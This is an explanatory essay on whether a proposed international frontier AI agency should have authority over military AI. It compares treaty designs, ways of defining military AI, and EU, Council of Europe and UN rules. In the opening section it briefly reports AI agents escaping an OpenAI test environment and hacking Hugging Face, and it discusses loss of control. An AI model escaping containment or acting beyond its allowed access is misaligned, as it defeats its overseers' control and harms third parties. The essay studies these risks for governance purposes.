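# Should an international frontier AI agency have authority over military AI?

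## The proposed agency and the risks it is meant to address

An international frontier AI agency is a proposed body that would set safety rules for the most capable artificial intelligence models, certify that states apply those rules, or send inspectors to check. No such agency exists, but researchers have published several designs for one, and in September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries asked the member states of the United Nations to explore creating an institution of this kind. The designs borrow from the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. Some include a military exemption, which would keep armed forces and intelligence services wholly or partly outside the agency's authority. Others call for full coverage, under which the rules apply to every frontier model, regardless of who builds it or for what purpose.

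### Frontier models, computing power and two dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Engineers create these models through training, an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the model performs well across many tasks, rather than by writing rules. These numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Nobody can tell from the weights how the model will behave. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, stress in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that no one can say with any certainty how a model would act in situations that differ from its training.

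Regulators can measure a training run by the number of calculations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as the multiplication of two numbers. A training threshold is the amount of FLOP above which a run falls under the rules. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. The measure is practical because a developer can estimate the computation before a run starts, when inspectors have no model to test, and because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But better algorithms and data get more out of the same computation over time, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger and stronger models.

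Different types of chips are usually compared by converting them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, so a building with a hundred chips each twice as fast as an H100 would count as 200.

The argument for an agency rests mostly on two dangers. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, *The Straits Times* reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that in July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The episode fits the first part of the definition better than the second, and it would have been much more serious if OpenAI could never have stopped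 the agents.

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous model, its weights or the know-how behind it to more states or groups. A spy who copied the weights from a developer's servers would give his government a finished model without the cost of training it. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than building one, as Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) observe in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, so many firms and states could use a model once they had it. A training threshold does not restrict someone who steals a model, because they don't need to train one.

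### Three designs

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than firms or AI projects. Each state's own regulator would apply common minimum standards to companies on its territory, and the IAIO would judge whether the state's oversight meets those standards. The proposal is modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

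The pressure to comply would come from trade. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could also refuse to sell specialised chips there. If a state must enforce these bans to keep its certificate, failing to do so would put its own market access at risk. Trager and colleagues note that this reverses the usual difficulty of international enforcement, because governments would have to act together to exempt a rule-breaker from punishment rather than to impose it.

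The arrangement also eases the worry that an international body might leak a leading laboratory's industrial secrets, because domestic officials would deal with the firms. States without the staff to monitor firms could ask the IAIO to do it for them. Trager and colleagues still warn that some governments might try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to frontier technology.

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which includes every system unless a state directs its development for a sensitive purpose, such as military or intelligence work. This definition exempts state military projects, so a certified state could run one of any size without risking its certificate. Trager and colleagues want a separate process for military systems, where they expect progress to be slow.

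An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, would give international staff a more direct role. The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed an International AI Agency of this kind. National regulators would remain, with rules that apply above set amounts of computing power, and the agency would monitor them. A companion agreement would deny advanced chips to states without certified rules.

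How much an inspectorate like this can see of a state's armed forces depends on the treaty behind it, and the nuclear treaties treat states unequally. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their peaceful nuclear activities to the IAEA. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their arsenals outside its inspections. When the IAEA finds a violation, it refers the matter to the UN Security Council, where the same five states hold vetoes. Anyone proposing "an IAEA for AI" has to decide whether some states would have the same privileges as those five.

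MIRI's researchers want something stricter than safety rules, a halt to progress towards artificial superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's researchers have worked out two versions of the proposal, the agreement in the paper by Scher and colleagues and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

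Both versions sort training runs by size. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring, and below 10^22 FLOP no approval is needed. The website draft also bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. For runs in the middle tier, it requires the state to report the run in advance and hand over the training code. The run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, but the agency may order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. These limits are below current practice. The open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the level at which the ban begins. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. The website draft describes its own numbers as best guesses.

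The website draft separately requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that the state has declared to the agency and that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Each performs 990 trillion operations a second at the standard precision for this count, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Running continuously at full speed, they would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22. Small unmonitored clusters could therefore easily be used to avoid the reporting duty, but they are poorly suited to breaking the ban.

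The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft covers armed forces by binding the state itself. Under Article IV, each party promises "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and to stop everyone within its jurisdiction from doing so, and a defence ministry is part of the state. Articles I to XI contain no exemption for the military. The list of covered clusters includes "every supercomputer", which would take in machines at weapons laboratories as well as universities.

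The draft treats military secrecy as a question of how to inspect. Article VII lets the agency vary its checks according to how sensitive a site is for national security. A note to the article recommends secure, narrowly scoped methods, so that inspectors can verify what the chips are doing without seeing military secrets stored on them. Surprise visits to suspected sites ("challenge inspections") need a majority vote of the governing council, and the state must then open the site within 24 hours. Both the inspected party and the party that asked for the visit must approve the inspectors. One provision could still allow a military exemption later. The council may authorise exceptions to the training limits by a two-thirds vote. The examples include safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and end with "other activities" that the agency's head deems safe. Military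 projects are not listed, but the wording does not exclude them.

The two versions differ most in who governs. The website draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each hold a seat, and other states are elected to the remaining ten. Each member has one vote and the draft provides for no veto, so a majority could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site over that government's objection. Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with only the United States and China and admits other powerful states as needed. They argue that the participation of these two governments is key to any agreement and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They also leave more of the checking to the two governments' own intelligence services. Access to an American military site could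 therefore be decided by a vote of fifteen states under the website draft, while under the other proposal the United States would deal mainly with China.

### Where matters stood in autumn 2026

The closest governments have come to asking for an agency is a declaration, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text and the first 22 signatories, who come from twenty countries and the European Commission. They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and they ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also say that UN member states should "explore creating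 an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, unlike a training threshold, which is based on how much computation was used to train it.

The word "military" does not appear in the Call. Its signatories declare that AI must remain under human control and that states and companies must develop and use it in line with international law. These phrases are broad enough to cover armed forces, but the signatories do not say whether the future institution's remit would include them. This is unsurprising, since they left much else open. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (*Hindustan Times*, 2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed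 exploring an institution, according to *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (WAM, the Emirati news agency, 2026).

None of the five permanent members of the Security Council, whose nuclear arsenals the IAEA does not inspect, was among the first signatories. The United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, made a separate arrangement that week. Their leaders agreed on a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) in the Indian newspaper *The Tribune*. Neither arrangement gives anyone the power to inspect.

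American and Chinese security experts had meanwhile published proposals that deal with the military directly. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings has convened with Tsinghua University since 2019. Their recommendations appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, and AsiaOne summarised them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He also asks the two governments to agree on what "meaningful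 human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has established what happened. On a call, the first country could explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about the existing crisis line between the American and Chinese militaries, because Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

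These proposals cover what the IAIO leaves out but include no inspectorate. They would govern how armed forces use AI, especially in cyber operations and around nuclear weapons, without limiting what military laboratories may train. Neither government had publicly endorsed them by mid-September.

### The two sides

Supporters of a military exemption argue that it is needed to get states to participate, meaning to join the agency and accept its obligations, not just endorse a declaration. They say the United States and China will not open military AI to an outside body, and an agency without those two would miss most of the models it exists to oversee. A civilian agency that both have joined is therefore worth more, in their view, than a comprehensive one that neither will enter. Supporters of full coverage reply that neither danger depends on who the customer is. A model that escapes its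 operators is just as dangerous if a defence ministry trained it, and stolen weights work equally well wherever they were taken from. They add that an exemption would encourage governments to declare civilian projects military to escape the rules, and that the most dangerous work would then move to places inspectors may not enter. The dispute depends on facts as much as on values, including whether the two governments would really stay out without an exemption, whether they would join even with one, and how far a model's risks change with the purpose for which it was trained.

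## What counts as military AI, and how existing rules draw the line

A military frontier model is harder to identify than a tank or a warship, though supporters and opponents of a military exemption both assume that officials can tell military models from civilian ones. The same weights can draft contracts for a bank and sort intercepted messages for a spy agency, and nothing in the file marks them as military or civilian. An exemption therefore has to depend on some fact outside the model, such as who built it or where the computers are. Two treaties could both exempt "military AI" but leave quite different models outside the agency's authority because they rely on different facts.

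### Five ways to draw the line

The *builder line* exempts a model built by the armed forces or an intelligence service, or by someone else under their direct authority. Inspectors can usually apply this line before training begins, since they only need to know who employs the engineers and who gives them orders. The line is harder to apply when a ministry pays a company to build a model but doesn't direct the work.

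Under the *purpose line*, a training run is military if it is meant for military or intelligence work, even when a company is paid to carry it out. The evidence of purpose is mostly contracts, budgets and declarations. The people who want the exemption may write these documents themselves, so they could relabel a run to qualify.

The *facility line* exempts whatever happens on a military or classified site. Outsiders can check it fairly easily, because a base has a marked boundary and a known location. But the exemption doesn't depend on what the computers there are used for, so a developer who trained an ordinary chatbot on a base would also be exempt.

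The *use line* exempts what armed forces or intelligence services do with a model, but the rules still cover the model in every other respect. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, similarly excludes state aircraft, meaning aircraft used in military, customs or police services. Unlike an aircraft, a model can be in use in a hospital and a command post at the same time, covered by the rules in the first and exempt in the second.

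The *system line* depends on the kind of product. In its narrow form it exempts only weapons, and in its broad form anything made for defence, from missile guidance to software that schedules repairs. Even the narrow form is hard to define, as governments have tried for more than a decade to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons and failed. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the talks on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the working description. Most states wanted to drop it, partly because keeping it might exclude weapons that injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only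 systems that can identify, select and engage a target, whereas Britain, Switzerland and others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disagreements to each state's interest in how much a future agreement would cover. States negotiating over an AI agency would have the same interest in how "military" is defined.

The lines also differ in when anyone can apply them. An inspector can learn the builder, the declared purpose and the site before a training run starts, but a model's use becomes clear only once the model exists, and sometimes long afterwards. If an agency approves training runs above a threshold, a line based on use would therefore exempt no training unless the treaty counted training as a military use. A defence ministry would have to report its run like anyone else, and would be exempt only once it began using the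 model.

### One proposal, two definitions

Trager and colleagues, whose IAIO would cover only civilian AI, use two of these lines. In their footnotes, they define civilian AI as "all AI except that built under the direct authority of the ..." for what they call sensitive purposes. This is the builder line with a condition about purpose, so a weather model that a state agency builds stays civilian. In the main text, they apply the use line, separating civilian from "state/military" AI by "the application context of the technology".

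The two definitions agree that a chatbot a company sells to shops is civilian and that a targeting model an army builds and keeps is military. They disagree about a commercial model that an army buys. The footnote classes it as civilian because no state directed its development, but the main text classes it as military once the army applies it to military work. They also disagree about a model that a defence ministry trains and later gives to hospitals. The footnote classes it as military and so exempts it, while the main text classes it as civilian and so covers it.

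When Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023, the builder line would have exempted very little at the frontier. They cite 2022 figures of about $3 billion in AI investment by the American government and about $47 billion by American firms, and they note that private industry produced the overwhelming majority of that year's cutting-edge models. The use line would have exempted military use of those same models. Trager and colleagues expect civilian rules to reach armed forces indirectly, because civilian technology underlies most military technology and civilian safety standards may become the norm by which people judge military systems. This indirect influence is strongest if a commercial model stays under the rules after an army has bought it, as it would under the footnote. The footnote also suits the IAIO's reliance on national regulators, who can more easily find out who built a model than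 what every customer does with it.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each line separately to five difficult cases. "Covered" means the agency keeps its authority, and "exempt" means it loses it. In the third case the laboratory uses its own computers, and in the fourth the armed forces' own staff do the training.

| Case | Builder line | Purpose line | Facility line | Use line | System line |
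|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial model runs on a classified network | Covered | Covered | That copy exempt, original training covered | Military use exempt, the rest covered | Weapons only: covered. Anything for defence: that copy exempt |
| A commercial model is fine-tuned for an intelligence service | Tuned version exempt only if the service does or directs the tuning | Tuned version exempt | Tuned version exempt while on a classified site | The service's use exempt | Weapons only: covered. Anything for defence: tuned version exempt, if intelligence counts as defence |
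| A defence ministry funds a run at a private laboratory | Exempt only if the ministry directs the work | Exempt if the aim is military | Covered | Run covered, later military use exempt | Weapons only: covered unless the model is for a weapon. Anything for defence: exempt |
| A military cluster trains a general-purpose model | Exempt | Unclear, since the model has no single aim | Exempt | Run covered, later military use exempt | Weapons only: covered. Anything for defence: exempt |
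| A state project has civilian and military aims | Exempt if the armed forces or an intelligence service are in charge | Depends on whether a partly military aim is enough | Exempt only on military sites | Run covered, later military use exempt | Weapons only: covered apart from weapons work. Anything for defence: the defence part exempt |

Armed forces already use commercial AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, mentions claims that AI models supported the American operation to take Nicolás Maduro out of Venezuela. It also recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department over the use of frontier models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The US government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Under either the builder line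 or the purpose line, an international agency would have kept authority over a commercial model throughout this dispute, but under the use line it would have lost authority over the uses that the company and the department were fighting about.

Fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job) complicates coverage because it produces a new version of a model the agency may already have examined. If a company fine-tunes the model in its own offices, everything stays covered under the builder line, but the tuned version is exempt under the purpose line. If the military service copies the weights onto its own machines and fine-tunes the model itself, the result is exempt under most of the lines. The agency would then know how the original model behaved in tests but nothing about the version the service uses. Even under full coverage, a training threshold might miss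 fine-tuning, which usually takes far less computation than the original training.

The purpose line works worst in the last two rows. A general-purpose model is useful to an army and a bank for the same reason, and a ministry could truthfully describe the training run as research, defence or industrial policy. Mixed projects are also becoming more common. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 lists defence among eleven flagship sectors and includes highly secured computing infrastructure for the EU. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's habit of governing military and civilian AI separately. RUSI reports that a British industry coalition has announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", whose co-designers include the defence contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK. Private firms would build that model, so the builder line would probably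 cover it. The result under the purpose line would depend on how the coalition described the model.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 draws the line mainly by use. Article 2(3), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*, excludes any AI system to the extent that it is sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether or not the system has been modified, and regardless of who built it or what type of entity sells, deploys or uses it. It therefore covers a private company that runs a system only for an army, and a fine-tuned commercial system in an intelligence service.

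Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, deals with systems that have both military and civilian uses (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). If an army lends a military system to a humanitarian operation, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and whoever uses the system there should make sure that it complies. A supplier that markets one system for both defence and policing also has to comply, although the military may use the system outside the Act. A civilian system is exempt when an army uses it for military purposes. Because the exemption contains the word "exclusively", a project with both military and civilian aims gets no general exemption.

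The exclusion was narrower in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which left out only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate, added national security in a compromise text. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), gives the Slovenian text's reasons for both exclusions. On defence, the text argued that public international law is the better framework for lethal force and other military activity. On national security, it relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves that subject to the member states alone.

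France then pressed hardest to keep the exclusion. According to leaked minutes of meetings between the member states' ambassadors, cited in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), the French representative said on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover every authority that acts for national security, including those outside the armed forces. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting. The Council settled on its text on 18 November, and Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that it followed the will of "a number of Member States" on this point. Ministers formally adopted the text on 6 December (Roccia, *A view from Brussels*). The European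 Parliament resisted the exclusion in the final negotiations but lost, in what a source there told Maggiore and colleagues was "one of the toughest" battles.

Critics replied that nobody could apply the line. ECNL and seven other organisations pointed out that the EU treaties mention military operations, assets and tasks but never define "military purposes". That leaves unclear whether soldiers on a peacekeeping mission who scan faces to identify people are doing so for a military purpose, and whether the answer changes if a civilian unit on the same mission runs the scanner. They found national security even harder to distinguish from other purposes, because a developer can't know in advance whether investigators will use a tool on a drug gang or on a bomb threat. They cited Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally made for national security but that police forces allegedly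 used as well. They proposed exempting only operations that military forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Exemptions for national security would have to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and would remain subject to EU law.

Critics of the AI Act's national-security exception also had a legal objection. In its 2020 judgment *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state does not escape EU law merely because a measure protects national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the judgment limits the exception to work that governments do without private actors. Article 2(3) of the Act also covers private entities, so she thinks the court may yet narrow it.

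She also doubts that the exemption will change much in practice. Security agencies often lack the money and skill to build AI themselves, and a supplier with both police and intelligence customers would have to maintain separate compliant and non-compliant products, which may not be profitable. This prediction is reasonable for firms that sell surveillance tools but much weaker for frontier models, since a large state that wanted its own model could pay for one even if it were unprofitable.

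The whole dispute was about surveillance and civil rights, and neither side seems to have had escaped models or stolen weights in mind. The Act's rules on general-purpose models do bear on those dangers, and they have a different scope. They apply to companies that place such models on the EU market, as the text in INNOQ's *Article 2* shows, while the military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems". In the Act, a system is the working product that someone builds around a model. The definition of a general-purpose model, which the digital policy group Open Future (2025) quotes, depends on the model's generality and its ability to perform many distinct tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". On a literal reading, a company that sells a model to the public and to an army keeps its duties for the model, even though the army's own system is exempt. For the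 most capable models, those duties partly concern loss of control. Bruun and colleagues report that this is one of four risks developers must assess by default under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

A model that a defence ministry trains and keeps for itself would probably fall outside these rules for a different reason, because nobody has placed it on the market. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU, and a secret model that helps decide whom to put under surveillance might well affect those rights.

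### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention was the first binding international treaty on AI. It excludes matters of national defence entirely, but lets each state choose whether to apply it to activities that protect national security. In the wording that SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* quotes, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention to activities" in the life of an AI system that relate to "the protection of its national security interests". A state that uses this exemption must still act consistently with international human-rights law and respect democratic institutions, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its proposal for the EU to join.

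*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the treaty's national-security clause a blanket exemption. According to the Explanatory Report, the clause covers every type of entity, including companies. The Council of Europe (2024) cautions that the report helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

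The national-security clause is a very loose purpose line. It applies from design onwards, so it can exempt training as well as use. It lacks the word "exclusively", which limits the EU's exclusion. An activity only has to be "related to" national security interests, and a state project with both security and civilian aims could easily meet that test. A commercial model might meet it too. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was on general release. RUSI reports that his grounds included concern for technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". If a party to the convention took the same view of a commercial model, it could argue that much of the work on that model fell outside the treaty.

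The Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence from its remit, and the European Commission gives this as the reason the treaty excludes defence. Responsibility for the national-security clause is harder to assign to one government. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based partly on interviews, finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. The Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible text that many states would join to a strict one that few would. They could accept flexible terms because the AI Act would bind EU members anyway. The United States also pressed for flexibility, mainly over private companies, with support from Canada, Japan and Britain. Campaigners blamed the negotiating states in general. An open letter on ECNL's website says they were planning a national-security exemption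 similar to the one in the AI Act, along with a possible carve-out for companies. CAIDP's *Open Letter to CoE AI Convention Negotiators* accuses states outside the Council of Europe of trying to weaken the treaty.

More than 90 organisations signed an appeal against what AlgorithmWatch, one of the groups behind it, called a "free pass" for national security. AlgorithmWatch warned that "national security" could cover face recognition in public spaces, border controls and the scanning of social media profiles. ECNL's version of the appeal, *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (5 March 2024), asked governments to reject blanket exemptions for defence as well. Some of these groups had complained the previous summer that the negotiators had shut them out of the drafting, according to EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*.

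The critics also proposed an alternative that would work for an AI agency. In a position paper published by ECNL (2023), the Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations observed that older human-rights treaties keep national security inside their scope. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, a state may restrict certain rights for national security, but only by a clear law and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. According to ECNL's summary, the conference suggested doing the same in the AI convention or leaving the balance to national courts. Under the Covenant's approach, a state must justify each departure from the rules, which a blanket exemption does not require. The drafters chose the exemption. Hoxtell judges that the compromises over security and private companies will probably make the treaty less effective, though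 they also made it easier for states outside Europe to accept.

### The United Nations' non-military mandate

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments meet companies, researchers and civil society. Both are limited to non-military uses of AI. This limit also draws the line by use, so the panel seems free to study a commercial model that armed forces also run, as long as it does not study how they use it. It is less clear whether the panel could study a model that a defence ministry trained and never released.

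Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the terms. Bruun and colleagues report that the Assembly adopted the result without a vote, so there is no roll call from which to tell who insisted on the limit. The most likely reason for it is that the UN was already discussing military AI elsewhere, in the talks on autonomous weapons and in a newer series of resolutions on AI in the military domain.

That other track is much less developed. In June 2025 Secretary-General Guterres called for a dedicated process on military AI. Many of the governments that sent him their views wanted any rules to depend on how armed forces apply AI and not on the technology itself, which again draws the line at use. In December 2025 the Assembly responded by scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for the following June. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North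 Korea and Burundi against.

The United States rejected the Global Dialogue in the Security Council the day before its launch in September 2025, even though the initiative excludes military AI. It argued that centralised control and global governance would stifle innovation, and it did not attend the launch.

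## The argument that an exemption is the price of great-power participation

The United States stayed away from a UN dialogue that had already left military AI out, which is awkward for the main defence of a military exemption. On that defence, the exemption is what the United States and China would charge for joining an agency, and the other states should pay it. The argument has four premises:

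1. An agency without the United States and China cannot govern frontier AI.
2. Both governments would refuse to join an agency with authority over their military programmes.
3. Both would join an agency without that authority.
4. The rules that remain after the exemption are worth having.

All four have to hold. The second and third are needed to show that the exemption would change whether a state joins. The exemption would be an unnecessary concession if China would join an agency that inspected its military laboratories, and it would weaken the rules without bringing China in if China would refuse to join any agency.

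### Price and sequence

Trager and colleagues also propose an agency limited to civilian AI, the IAIO, but they do not claim that Washington and Beijing would boycott anything wider. They put civilian rules before military ones for three reasons. Private firms lead the frontier, so the serious risks should appear there first. Civilian rules are feasible now because the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping offer models to copy. And arms control is slow and often fails, so its difficulties should not hold up everything else. They also call military AI an urgent problem, want governments to work on it in parallel, and hope that monitoring methods tried out on companies will later work for armies.

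The exemption is a lasting term of the bargain under the price argument but a temporary stage under the sequencing argument. If Washington announced that it would admit inspectors to its weapons laboratories, the price argument would no longer hold, but the sequencing argument would lose only part of its third reason.

Few writers, if any, explicitly argue that a military exemption is needed to secure great-power participation. Hoxtell comes near it in his study of the Council of Europe's AI convention, where he describes European negotiators accepting a looser text to get a more global treaty. But what they conceded was the precision of the obligations, which had little to do with the military. EU governments kept defence out of the AI Act for another reason, their sovereign right to protect national security and their defence capabilities, as Csernatoni (2024) notes in *Governing Military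 AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*. A government can hold that view even if every other state would accept inspection. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) proposes separating military from civilian uses through an "AI cartel" for yet another reason, that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

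Parts of the sequencing argument have held up better than others since 2023. Its claim about private firms rests partly on investment. In 2022, the year Trager and colleagues used, American firms invested about sixteen times as much in AI as the American government did. Armed forces still seem to depend on those firms. The American military has used Anthropic's Claude in Iran, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how defence contractors are forming partnerships with AI companies to build military products on frontier models.

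A government could still build a dangerous model despite this spending gap. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), puts existing national training thresholds at around 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s could complete a run of that size in about four months at full speed, and would cost roughly $310 million at 2025 prices. Real clusters run well below full speed, and buildings, electricity and engineers would add to the cost, but a large defence ministry could afford several times that sum. Keeping up with the leading firms would cost far more. Belfield expects the largest runs of 2030 to use tens of millions of H100-equivalents if past trends continue. Even ten million would cost over $300 billion at the 2025 price, although newer chips will bring that price down. A state could therefore cross a regulatory threshold long before it caught up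 with the leading firms.

The claim that civilian rules are feasible looks weaker than it did in 2023, when every leading AI state was discussing domestic regulation and Trager and colleagues saw an international layer as the natural next step. Governments have since written many AI policies. Hoxtell cites an OECD count of more than 1,300 national and international ones, but the vast majority are not binding.

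The nuclear record supports the warning about arms control. A note to the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website lists the IAEA's founding statute in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, and START in 1991 as separate steps. START, which cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, took nine years' work. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. But the dates also count against sequencing, because START came 35 years after the IAEA's statute, and military rules for AI that took even a third as long would come too late for the systems that firms and governments are building now.

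### Whether an agency could do without them

The argument for the first premise is that most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China. Trager and colleagues reproduce 2022 figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index, in which the two countries received about 70 per cent of private AI investment among the fifteen countries listed. In the same index, the United States had 16 of that year's 36 significant machine-learning systems, Britain had eight and China had three. This count supports American membership much more strongly than Chinese membership, though DeepSeek's models have since strengthened the case for China.

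Other states do have some leverage. They could refuse to buy AI products from countries outside the agency, much as the American aviation regulator can ban airlines from countries whose safety oversight falls short. Trager and colleagues think a small group of states could start the scheme and admit others later, and that the mere possibility of a smaller club might push the larger group towards agreement. On military AI, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* advises middle powers to continue the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits however much the United States and China take part, since they could still share expertise and agree on common rules.

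That advice suits countries that mainly use AI, but it does little about the laboratories that develop the most capable models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so the harm came before any sale abroad. A coalition could go further and bar all AI from states without approved oversight of development. Applied to the United States, however, that would mean giving up ChatGPT, Claude and the many products built on them, which few governments would do for long. The first premise is therefore right that an agency must eventually include both powers, but it does not show that both must be members on the first day.

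### Why governments refuse military inspection

Inspection could expose most of what a military laboratory wants to hide. Tests of a model show what it can do, which lets a rival measure the gap between the two sides and detect any bluff. Training data can reveal targets. If a navy has fine-tuned a model on recordings of one country's submarines, an inspector who sees the data learns whom the navy is listening to and how well it hears them. Weaknesses may be the most sensitive information, because a safety evaluation is largely a record of how a system fails. Csernatoni gives the example of an enemy who alters a targeting system so that it mistakes school buses for military vehicles. An evaluator's report would help that enemy find weaknesses to exploit.

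Inspecting AI models also carries a risk that inspecting missiles does not. Some tests need access to a model's internal parameters, or weights, as Trager and colleagues point out, and anyone who copies a model can move it over the internet or on an ordinary storage device. A careless inspection could therefore spread the weights that the agency wanted to contain.

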